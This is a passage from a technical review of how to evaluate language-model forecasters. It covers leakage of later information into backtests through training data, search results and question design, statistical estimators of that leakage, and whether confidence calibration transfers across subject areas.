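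In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the values of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices and inflation rates, and to state whether they already knew each one. When the prompt gave no date, GPT-5 claimed to know 39% of the outcomes. When the prompt told it to answer as of the month before the outcome, it claimed to know 1%. Its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%, compared with about 27% for guessing. For instance, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 out of four options, which a backtest would count as a successful forecast.

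GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also stopped claiming knowledge and stayed as accurate as before. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46%, but its accuracy didn't change much either. Keeping only the facts that a model says it doesn't know also fails to remove leaked answers from a backtest. GPT-5 correctly answered 75% of the questions about such facts from the period its knowledge demonstrably covered, compared with 33% for facts from after that period.

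The remaining option is to use only questions from after the cutoff, which works if the cutoff date is right. Paleka and colleagues give evidence that GPT-4o's may not be. Its official cutoff was October 2023, and it responded that it had no information about later events. When they wrote in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. The press had discussed such a meeting in October, so the date may have been a guess. Developers may also train on user feedback collected after the main training text, and a chat product's built-in instructions can mention recent events. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date instead.

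Stated cutoffs can also be far too late. Llama-3.3-70B's stated cutoff is December 2023, but Qian and colleagues found that its accuracy on their financial facts fell to about chance for facts dated after mid-2021.

### Later information in search results and input data

A forecaster with web search can look up the outcome, so experimenters usually restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues explain that this often fails because site owners update pages without changing the publication date, old articles carry sidebars with new headlines, and search engines often lack the date a page first appeared. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages from January to September 2024, returned one dated 14 January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*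 (2026) audited Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions and DuckDuckGo's on 389, and found that the leaked pages substantially inflated forecasting scores.

Search rankings can leak information even when every page is authentic, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with COVID-19. A forecaster could infer from these results that the institute would later become newsworthy.

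*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) measures how much a model's reasoning depends on leaked information. The method splits the written rationale for a forecast into single claims and looks up a date for each. It then weights each claim by its *Shapley value*, the average change in the forecast when the claim is added to different subsets of the others. On 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all three models tested, claims from after the forecast date carried 16.7% to 18.5% of the weight when models used date-filtered search. Without search, they carried at most 0.6%, so nearly all of the leakage came from the retrieved pages. These figures measure how much of the reasoning is contaminated, not how much the leaks improve the score. They may be somewhat high because the method treats a vague date such as "2023" as the last day of that year.

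Deleting contaminated pages can itself introduce bias. Suppose an article predicted the wrong outcome and its publisher later added a correction. A forecaster at the time would have read the misleading version, but the model never sees it if a filter removes the page. Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes the model look better than it would have been.

Numbers in the prompt can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. A prompt for a forecast as of 2000 that includes Enron's 1999 earnings from such a database therefore contains information from 2002.

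### Questions that give away their answers

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. An experimenter who builds a backtest in 2025 can include this question only if its answer is already known, and before 2026 the only answer that could be known was No. A forecaster who knows the date of the test can therefore infer the answer without knowing anything about the Queen's health. Paleka and colleagues call this *logical leakage*. It affected at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark and at least 10% in another.

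One proposed remedy is to admit a question only if the experimenter could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the evaluation. This excludes questions with distant deadlines that happened to resolve early. Those questions aren't a fair sample of all questions with distant deadlines, even though they look like a convenient stand-in for unresolvable ones.

Questions written from news articles have a related bias towards reported events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that closes in early 2025. In 2024, a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would be zero. But few journalists write about the revenue of a company that no longer exists, so a program that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce that question.

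Generated questions can also contain clues to their answers in their wording. Paleka and colleagues got more than 80% accuracy from weak classifiers on the yes-or-no questions from Daily Oracle, the benchmark behind the five-year decline in the previous section. The language models did far worse, so they probably made little use of the clues. But a forecaster fitted to such questions could learn to exploit them, and that skill would be useless elsewhere. Paleka and colleagues also estimate that more than 90% of the questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One example is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

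### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, found several of these problems in one dataset. Four language models forecast whether each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials would finish or stop early. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come before a drug's approval. About 75% of the 675 finished. The trial information came from the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

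The registry's enrolment field leaked many of the answers, though it looks like part of a trial's design. Once a trial ends, the field shows how many patients actually enrolled. Median enrolment was 296 for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. Ranking trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.755, better than a decision-tree model that used all the fields (0.716). Planned enrolment, which a forecaster could have known at the start, scored 0.455, no better than guessing. Without the enrolment field, the tree model's score fell to 0.556, but the language models' scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.05.

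The language models had also memorised many of the trials. Fezzi gave each model only a trial's design, without the title, identifier or enrolment, and asked for its registry number. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. A model can't guess such a number from a trial's design. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because they answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials.

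A common test for memory is to split trials by the date their results were posted in the registry and check whether accuracy drops for the newest. With enrolment left out of the inputs, Claude's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.915 for results posted by 2022 to 0.886 for those posted from 2025 on. The tree model can't remember trials, yet its AUC with enrolment included fell from 0.789 to 0.550 between the same groups. On its face, this suggests that newer trials are harder to forecast and that Claude's skill holds up on them.

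Neither conclusion follows. Every trial had collected its main outcome data before Claude's cutoff in June 2026, and Claude named 66% of the trials in the newest group, so the split did not set aside any trials that Claude could not have known about. The tree model got worse because low enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had stopped. Among trials with results posted by 2022, stopped trials had a median of 63 patients and completed ones 311. From 2025 on, stopped trials had more patients than completed ones (358 against about 229), because they had run for longer before stopping.

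Fezzi then collected 136 other trials whose registry status became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff date. All four models did much worse on them.

| Model | Training cutoff | AUC, 675 original trials | AUC, 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
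| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not stated | 0.716 | 0.574 |

(Both columns leave out enrolment.)

The models may no longer have been able to rely on memory, but the later trials may also be harder to predict. Nine trials stopped after June 2026, and the stated reason was an interim analysis of the data in only one. The stated reasons for the others were mostly sponsor decisions, funding, recruitment or drug supply, which are hard to foresee from a trial's design.

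To tell the two explanations apart, Fezzi compared models with different cutoffs. Of the 136 trials, 93 became final before the end of June 2026, so Claude could have seen their outcomes but GPT-5.5 could not. If Claude's advantage came from memory, its lead should be larger on these trials than on the other 43, whose outcomes neither model could have seen. Instead, its lead was smaller on them, at 0.01 compared with 0.24 (95% interval for the difference, 0.04 to 0.45). Two similar comparisons with Gemini also went against the memory explanation, but they were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

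This is some evidence for the harder-trials explanation, but I don't think it is strong. Only nine of the 43 trials stopped, so the lead of 0.24 is probably partly luck. Claude may also have read little about the 93 trials, because training text contains less about the last months before a cutoff. The recalled registry numbers show that Claude could draw on memory for the original trials, but it is unclear how much of its drop from 0.90 to 0.72 comes from losing that memory.

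### Why scores alone cannot measure leakage

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions where leakage was impossible. For each of five flagship models, they took ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff and divided them into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half relative to the human crowd's forecasts, by up to 0.061 Brier points, so the usual check would have wrongly flagged all four as contaminated.

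The likely cause is *recency*, the legitimate advantage a model has on questions close to its cutoff because its knowledge is most current there. Leakage also improves forecasts on the earlier side of the split, so both produce the same pattern.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of ordinary backtest data can separate the two. Let $g$ be the time from the model's cutoff to a question's resolution, with negative values for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Write $m(g)$ for the model's observed Brier score, $m_0(g)$ for the score it would get from legitimate information alone, and $L(g)$ for the improvement due to leakage:

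$$m(g) = m_0(g) - L(g), \qquad L(g) \ge 0, \qquad L(g) = 0 \text{ for } g \ge 0$$

After the cutoff, nothing can leak, so the observed score is the score without leakage. Before the cutoff, the observed score is the score without leakage minus the improvement from leakage, and both are unknown. Suppose a model scores 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Its earlier score might have been 0.20 without leakage, which improved it by 0.08. Or nothing may have leaked, and the model knew more about the earlier period. Both explanations predict the same forecasts and outcomes, so asking more questions won't distinguish them.

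Under the theorem, the inflation in this example could be anything from 0 to 0.88, because the Brier score without leakage could be as bad as 1. If we assume that the model without leakage would do no worse than always answering 50%, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.13, which is still wider than most differences between forecasters. Equal scores on both sides of the split don't show that a backtest is free of leakage either, since the earlier questions could have been harder and leakage could have made up the difference.

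### How much a partial memory helps

Even a vague memory of an outcome can distort a Brier score a lot. Zhang and Stadie model the leak as a pull towards the truth. If $P_h$ is the honest forecast, $Y$ the outcome (1 or 0) and $w$ the strength of the pull, the leaked forecast is

$$P = (1-w)P_h + wY$$

With $w = 0$ the model remembers nothing, and with $w = 1$ it reports the outcome with certainty. Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives

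$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_h - Y)$$

The pull therefore shrinks the error by a factor of $1-w$. The Brier score squares the error, so if the honest score was $b = (P_h - Y)^2$, the leaked score is $(1-w)^2 b$. The improvement is

$$b - (1-w)^2 b = w(2-w)\,b$$

With $w = 0.5$, the factor $w(2-w)$ is 0.75, so a model that moves its forecast halfway to the truth gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. Suppose the honest forecast was 40%, and the event happened, for a score of 0.36. Moving halfway to 100% gives a forecast of 70% and a score of 0.09, an improvement of 0.27 out of a possible 0.36. Even $w = 0.3$ gives 51% of the full benefit.

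The factor $b$ also shows which questions leakage affects most. If a model would have given 95% to an event that happened, its score without leakage would be 0.0025, and leakage could barely improve it. Leakage improves scores most on outcomes the model would otherwise have thought unlikely, provided that the training text covered them well. This is a problem for held-out splits because those are also the questions on which an experimenter most needs to see the errors the model would make without leakage.

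Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same text, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. They randomly assigned each question between 0 and 64 documents. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the hardest fifth of the questions gained 13 times as much as the easiest fifth. The formula fitted most groups well but predicted too large a gain on the hardest questions, where the model moved less towards the truth. The experiment used a single base model and added the leaks after its main training, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to other models.

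### Two ways to measure leakage

An experimenter needs more than the scores to get around the theorem. Zhang and Stadie describe two estimators, each of which adds one assumption about how the model would have scored without the leaked answers.

*Regression discontinuity* looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the training text, whereas memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff. The estimate compares the Brier score just after the cutoff with the score just before it:

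$$J = \lim_{g \downarrow 0} m(g) - \lim_{g \uparrow 0} m(g)$$

If scores average 0.15 just before the cutoff and 0.19 just after it, the estimated leakage is 0.04. This assumes that scores would not jump at that date without leakage. A new source of questions that starts in the same month would violate that assumption.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* includes a rough version of this test. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff a few months later. A change in the questions would not easily explain two jumps at different dates, but the scores are averaged over whole quarters, so they can't distinguish a sudden jump from a steep, gradual change.

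The estimate applies only to questions near the cutoff, and thin coverage of the last months can make it too small. It can also be too large, as in the planted-leak experiment, where the estimated jump was 0.052, about twice the true average benefit of 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the model learned to lean towards No. That did little harm to its scores on questions from before the cutoff but worsened them on later questions.

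Li, Wan and colleagues made a *difference-in-differences* correction with an older control model. This method compares how much two models' error rises from the earlier questions to the later ones. The analyst subtracts the rise for a clean model, which can't have seen any of the answers, from the rise for the tested model. Suppose the tested model's error rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the clean model's from 0.17 to 0.22. The estimated leakage is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03, so the tested model's corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The clean model can be less accurate overall because the correction uses only the changes in error.

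This estimator assumes that, without leakage, both models' errors would have risen by the same amount. A weak clean model can easily break this assumption. If it makes little use of recent knowledge, its error hardly rises as that knowledge goes stale, and the subtraction counts the tested model's larger rise from stale knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, their estimate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose to 0.055. The tree model in the cancer-trial audit would be a bad clean model for another reason, because its score fell along with the leak in the enrolment field.

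With GPT-5 as the clean model, none of the five models that Zhang and Stadie tested showed significant leakage, even though all five had done better on the earlier questions. But the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.046 to 0.098. In the planted-leak experiment, 64 documents per question produced a gain of 0.063, so a model could have been exposed to many documents about the outcomes and still passed.

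One jump did appear, at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. It was 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), measured against forecasts that two related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes existed. This estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump of 0.034 that could be due to chance. I'd treat the jump as a good reason to distrust GPT-5.5's scores on questions from before that date, but not as a precise measure of how much to correct them. The method does detect known leaks. On a set of coding problems with documented contamination, it showed jumps of about 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each at the model's own cutoff.

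### Replaying the past from a frozen archive

Some researchers keep later information out of search results by replacing the live web with an archive that ends at the forecast date. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions with an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments. The database checks the creation time of each document the model requests and returns nothing from after the forecast date.

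Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested. Qwen3-32B improved the most, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179. So retrieval can help without leaked pages. Retrieval hurt forecasts most on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one on the Billboard chart. Nearly all of these resolved No, but the models treated fans' excitement on Reddit as evidence for Yes.

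The choice of questions is a weakness of Hindcast. Ye and colleagues kept a market only if an automated check found that Reddit posts from before its close strongly supported the side that won. They then balanced the outcomes and topics, which left 216 questions from a pool of 3,427. As Wang, Wang and Deng point out in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), requiring support from Reddit posts favours questions that the archive already answers. It also leaves out markets where the posts strongly supported the losing side. The measured benefit of search therefore applies to questions where the public evidence mostly supported the correct answer, and nobody can check whether an unresolvable question is one of them.

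Wang, Wang and Deng built a replay environment, FABench, with 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. Its archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before that date and the last earlier versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. The search program ranks pages using word statistics from the archive alone, so a name's later fame does not affect the ranking.

FABench also lets models search the live web, but a second language model checks each page first. This reviewer isn't given the question or the answer. If it had the answer, it might remove a legitimate forecast for being correct, as the filter in another environment did with an awards prediction published two days before the announcement. The reviewer withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, even though the search engine had already filtered by date. When it rechecked 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found only 14 leaks it had missed the first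 time.

The archive can't contain later pages, so it provides a check on the web results. With the archive alone, models improved about four fifths as much as they did with both the archive and the web. Most of the benefit of search in FABench must therefore come from legitimate information.

A frozen archive doesn't prevent a model from recalling answers it saw in training, so the forecast date still has to come after the training cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff, in June 2026, is just before the forecast date. The developers of the five open models in the study don't publish cutoffs, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate some of them. They argue that none of the models had learned the outcomes in training, because without search the best one did only slightly better than always answering 50%. That result rules out widespread recall of the answers, but not weak recall of some of them. The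 question set also can't be used to test any model whose training text extends past 1 July, though Wang and colleagues can generate a new set for a later date.

The choice of questions is also a problem in FABench. Some deadlines are as late as the end of December, but every question had resolved by 17 September. A question with a December deadline could be included only if it resolved early, which usually means that the event happened. The GPT-6 models ran in software that showed them the date of the test, so they could in principle have made this inference. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that question writers could see some outcomes. They discarded 31 of the 292 questions that their agents drafted and left out another seven that had not resolved.

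## Splits that leave out a whole subject area

A split by date tests the forecaster on later questions about the same subjects. For example, a forecaster that learns from last year's elections and share prices is tested on this year's. But many uncheckable questions come from subjects where nobody has any answers to learn from, such as what an AI system internally believes. *Leave-one-domain-out testing* imitates that situation by hiding every answer in one subject area, or *domain*, from the forecaster.

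### Rotating the held-out subject

The experimenter sorts the questions into subjects, fits the forecaster on all but one, and scores it on the one left out. That subject then goes back in, the next one comes out, and so on until every subject has had a turn. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies the method to programs that detect malicious prompts, writes the score for turn $i$ as

$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

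where $D_i$ is the subject left out and $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the forecaster fitted on all the others. Each turn is a *fold*. The left-out subject must also play no part in choosing the model or its settings. *REVELIO* (2025), a study that estimates how demanding people find a task, removes the target domain from both steps.

The average over the folds estimates performance on a typical new subject. The worst fold matters too, because nobody can check whether an uncheckable subject is typical. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) has a small example, a method that converts written survey answers into points on a rating scale and has one temperature setting to calibrate. It chose the right point 62% of the time across eight kinds of survey question, but only 3 times out of 9 for questions about importance. The worst result is partly bad luck when folds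 are this small. If the true rate were 62% for every kind of question, at least one of eight nine-item folds would still score that low almost half the time.

The low score on the importance questions also doesn't show that the calibration failed to carry over, because the temperature fitted without them was 0.15, the same as the temperature for all eight kinds together. The method would have done equally badly on them if they had been included. Leaving a subject out changed the temperature only for the satisfaction questions, so those questions must account for the whole drop from 67% (with one temperature for everything) to 62%.

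To measure what leaving a subject out costs, an experimenter needs a second forecaster that did learn from that subject, and has to score both on the same fresh questions:

$$T_i = E(f_{-i}, D_i) - E(f_{+i}, D_i)$$

Here $f_{-i}$ is the forecaster fitted without subject $i$, and $f_{+i}$ is the one fitted with it. Both answer the same questions, so a hard subject doesn't by itself produce a difference between them. The transfer gap defined earlier takes its control from the fitted subjects, so it also includes any difference in difficulty between those subjects and the new subject.

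### Where one subject ends and another begins

Questions in different categories can depend on the same events. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, used questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025 and whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6050 on 13 June. One could file the first under geopolitics and the second under finance, but tariff news moves share prices, so a forecaster fitted to the tariff answer has learned something about the held-out finance questions. Any held-out split has to keep each event's questions together, and here that applies across categories as well as within them.

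Some ready-made categories overlap even more. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, sorted into categories that include both "Politics" and "Elections". A split that left out "Elections" but kept "Politics" would be a weak test.

In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, small predictors that read a model's internal activations. Each probe estimates from the question alone how often the model would answer it correctly. The Brier score, where lower is better, compares this estimate with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct. For the model Qwen3-8B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems, a probe trained on other MATH problems scored 0.047. A probe trained on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, scored 0.068, and one trained on trivia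 questions scored 0.127. Leaving out MATH therefore looks fairly harmless if other mathematics stays in the training data, but much worse if it doesn't. *When Benchmarks Lie* also distinguishes between leaving out one dataset and leaving out its whole category.

Questions can also be split by something other than subject. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the test questions came from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions. This split is a good check that the model hasn't just learned one outlet's style, but Fox News (in the test set) and CNN (in the training set) cover many of the same subjects.

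### Different scores with nothing fitted

Models do better on some subjects than others even without recalibration. Karkar and Chopra filtered about 10,000 questions down to 392 and sampled 150, with 25 in each of six categories. Four models answered without search or news. Each cell below gives accuracy, Brier score and ECE.

| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
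| Entertainment | 68%, 0.23, 0.18 | 68%, 0.28, 0.20 | 64%, 0.33, 0.26 | 52%, 0.24, 0.20 |
| Finance | 44%, 0.31, 0.31 | 48%, 0.35, 0.29 | 40%, 0.33, 0.27 | 56%, 0.26, 0.20 |
| Geopolitics | 84%, 0.12, 0.12 | 84%, 0.32, 0.36 | 88%, 0.40, 0.45 | 84%, 0.14, 0.09 |
| Politics | 68%, 0.22, 0.25 | 64%, 0.27, 0.29 | 72%, 0.38, 0.42 | 64%, 0.21, 0.17 |
| Sports | 48%, 0.28, 0.33 | 48%, 0.26, 0.23 | 60%, 0.45, 0.49 | 52%, 0.28, 0.26 |
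| Technology | 68%, 0.25, 0.27 | 64%, 0.27, 0.35 | 72%, 0.42, 0.47 | 68%, 0.24, 0.23 |

All four models were most accurate on geopolitics, and that difference is probably real. The ECE figures are much less informative. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spreads 25 forecasts evenly over five bins would typically have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance, so most of GPT-5's variation between 0.09 and 0.26 could be noise.

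Some of GPT-4.1's figures can't be right as they stand. It got 88% of the geopolitics questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its answer was always on the same side of 50% as its probability, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could be no higher than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The likely explanation is that the model gave its confidence in whichever answer it chose, and the scoring treated that number as the probability of Yes. A correct No with 90% confidence would then score 0.81 instead of 0.01. The same problem may affect GPT-5.2 in Nel's data, where only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50% although 60% of the questions resolved No.

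Base rates also distort comparisons between subjects. In Nel's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score on elections (0.172) than on entertainment (0.187). But only 5 of the 24 election questions resolved Yes, so a constant forecast of the base rate would have beaten the model there with a score of 0.165. On entertainment, the constant forecast would have scored 0.231, clearly worse than the model. On eight questions about financial markets, the model scored 0.203, compared with 0.109 for the constant forecast.

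The differences between subjects also depend on what information is in the prompt. When Karkar and Chopra added up to ten news snippets to each prompt, GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, and DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. One question was whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. With the snippets, a model misread MATS as the Mid-America Trucking Show and changed its answer from a correct Yes to a wrong No.

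None of these results show whether calibration carries over from one subject to another. A model could be right 84% of the time on geopolitics and 52% on sports and be perfectly calibrated on both, as long as its confidence was correspondingly lower on sports. Finding out whether calibration carries over requires fitting something on one subject and testing it on another.

### Calibration fitted on one subject and tested on another

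In an early experiment of this kind, limited to arithmetic, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence after each answer. The roughly 10,000 training examples all involved addition or subtraction, and the target confidence for each was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. Lin and colleagues then tested the model on multiplication and division, and on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208.

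On the questions with several correct answers, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, much better than the 0.341 from always giving the constant that worked best in training. GPT-3 was still underconfident on these questions, because its median accuracy was 65%, up from 21% on the training tasks. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153). The probabilities that the untrained model assigned to its own answers scored better, at 0.104. Lin and colleagues describe the result as good generalisation to both tests, which seems too favourable for multiplication and division.

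Simple recalibration can carry over from one dataset to another if the model is overconfident on both or underconfident on both. A correction that lowers every probability makes an underconfident model's calibration worse. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt scaling on each of three datasets and applied it to the other two. Calibration improved for every pair, and a correction from another dataset sometimes worked better than one fitted on the dataset itself.

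A confidence correction fitted on one set of questions may be the wrong size for another. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared temperature scaling with a method that does not use the correct answers. Chat models tend to be more overconfident than their *base models*, the versions from before the final stages of training. BaseCal trains a small map from the chat model's internal state to the base model's, and uses the result to estimate confidence. Tan and colleagues fitted both methods on one dataset and tested them on another, using four sets of factual questions. On a new dataset, the average expected calibration error of BaseCal's map was within 0.0005 of its average on the dataset it was trained on, whereas temperature scaling's was 0.089 higher. They attribute the increase to differences in how often the model was right on each dataset.

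A gap of zero is less impressive if calibration was already poor. For Llama-3.1-8B, BaseCal's map had an average ECE of about 0.20 on the four datasets when trained on each dataset's own questions, compared with 0.06 for temperature scaling. Adding each method's gap gives an ECE on new datasets of roughly 0.20 for BaseCal and 0.15 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling lost most of its lead but apparently remained better calibrated.

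In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried a bigger jump, from mathematics to factual questions. Their *companion calibrator*, CoCal, is a small separate network that reads Qwen3-8B's internal state as the model answers and estimates the chance that the answer is right. A version trained only on mathematics had an average ECE of 0.103 on five mathematics benchmarks and 0.104 on five sets of factual questions, although Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 64% to 31%.

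Two methods that train the language model itself to state its confidence, RLCR and DCPO, did far worse. RLCR's ECE rose from 0.105 to 0.354, and DCPO's rose from 0.139 to 0.483. The model trained with RLCR kept the level of confidence it had learned for mathematics, averaging 60% there and 62% on factual questions, while its accuracy fell from 54% to 31%.

CoCal's average ECE stayed stable, but its ECE varied a lot between the factual datasets. It was 0.032 on one and 0.143 on another, where CoCal was underconfident. The companion also became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For the version with the best AUC on mathematics, AUC fell from 0.896 there to 0.726 on the factual datasets.

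Yang, Wu and colleagues' probes also read the internal states of Qwen3-8B, and they failed badly on the same kind of change in subject. The probe trained on MATH scored 0.047 on MATH but 0.857 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, which is worse than the 0.311 that random numbers would have scored. Qwen3-8B gets 83% of the MATH questions right but only 3% of the SimpleQA questions, so a score of 0.857 means that the probe gave most of the SimpleQA questions a very high chance of success. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that confidence signals in internal states carried over between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

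*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes the only one of these experiments that starts from forecasting. Its model, OpenForecaster-8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 52,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For the news questions, the model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is correct, and training rewards both accuracy and a good Brier score. After training, the model was also better calibrated on SimpleQA and two sets of exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, none of which involve forecasting.

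This is encouraging, because the training rewarded honest probabilities about news events and calibration also improved on quite different questions. But the comparison is with the same model before training, so it shows only that some calibration carried over. The model might still be less well calibrated on SimpleQA than it would be after training on similar questions. The answers to all three benchmarks are also known, and many probably appear in the model's training text. The model may have learned to detect whether it has memorised an answer, which wouldn't help with a claim that nobody has settled.

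Changing the question format can prevent transfer even within forecasting. Training on 20,000 short-answer news questions raised the model's score on other such questions from −0.009 to 0.086 (on a version of the Brier score where higher is better), while training on 20,000 yes-or-no market questions raised it only to 0.004. Short-answer training alone also didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The two training sets differed in source and period too, so format may not be the whole explanation.

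### Why some corrections carry over and others don't

The size of the shift between subjects matters, but the subjects' names are a poor guide to it. SimpleQA and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions, yet the Qwen3-8B probe trained on SimpleQA scored 0.426 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.116 for TriviaQA's own probe. The SimpleQA probe had learned to predict failure, so its forecasts were far too pessimistic on TriviaQA, where the model gets 60% of the questions right. Much of what looks like a change of subject in these studies is a change in how often the model succeeds, which an experimenter can also produce by splitting one subject into easy and hard questions.

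A correction that only learns the right overall level of confidence will fail whenever that level changes. This explains the results for temperature scaling and RLCR fairly well. A method that reads the model's state can in principle lower its confidence when the model is less accurate, as CoCal mostly did. The probes also read the model's state, but they didn't do this. One plausible reason is that their input came only from the question, whereas CoCal also used the state produced while the model wrote its answer. This is only a guess, because their training data also differed and SimpleQA is much harder for the model than any of CoCal's test sets.

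Leave-one-domain-out testing allows fitting on several subjects, but the evidence that this solves the problem is weak. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained a probe on trivia and school mathematics together and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects. For the model gpt-oss-20b, the combined probe scored 0.082 (lower is better), better than both single-subject probes (0.107 and 0.133). For Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.142, worse than both (0.126 and 0.112). *REVELIO* compared training on several domains with training on one, using the same amount of data, and found a significant benefit in only one of eight comparisons.

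*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) suggests a more specific condition, that a calibrator trained on many classification tasks should work on a new task if it falls within the region those tasks cover. The paper describes each task by the model's average confidence and average accuracy at each step through a series of examples. This condition helps explain much of the evidence above, but it isn't much help with uncheckable questions, because placing a task in that region requires the model's accuracy, which nobody can compute without answers.

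### The missing test on forecasting questions

There appears to be no published leave-one-domain-out study of forecasting questions. The results above come either from comparing forecasts across subjects without fitting anything, or from trying to transfer calibration between tasks that mostly aren't forecasting. Most of the transfer experiments also train on one dataset and test on another, which is a harder test than training on all subjects but one.

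The closest work on forecasts fits and tests its methods within the same subject. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) recalibrates forecasts of scientific results separately in three collections of biological data. Even after recalibration, Brier scores were 0.203 to 0.245 on the hardest collection, compared with 0.165 to 0.209 on one of the others. The paper states that the procedure needs representative past outcomes from the same domain, so it can't be used for a new type of experiment that lacks them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes to improve the calibration of a forecasting model on OpenForesight, the news questions behind OpenForecaster-8B. A good result on a mixture of news subjects doesn't show how well the probes would do on a subject missing from their training data.

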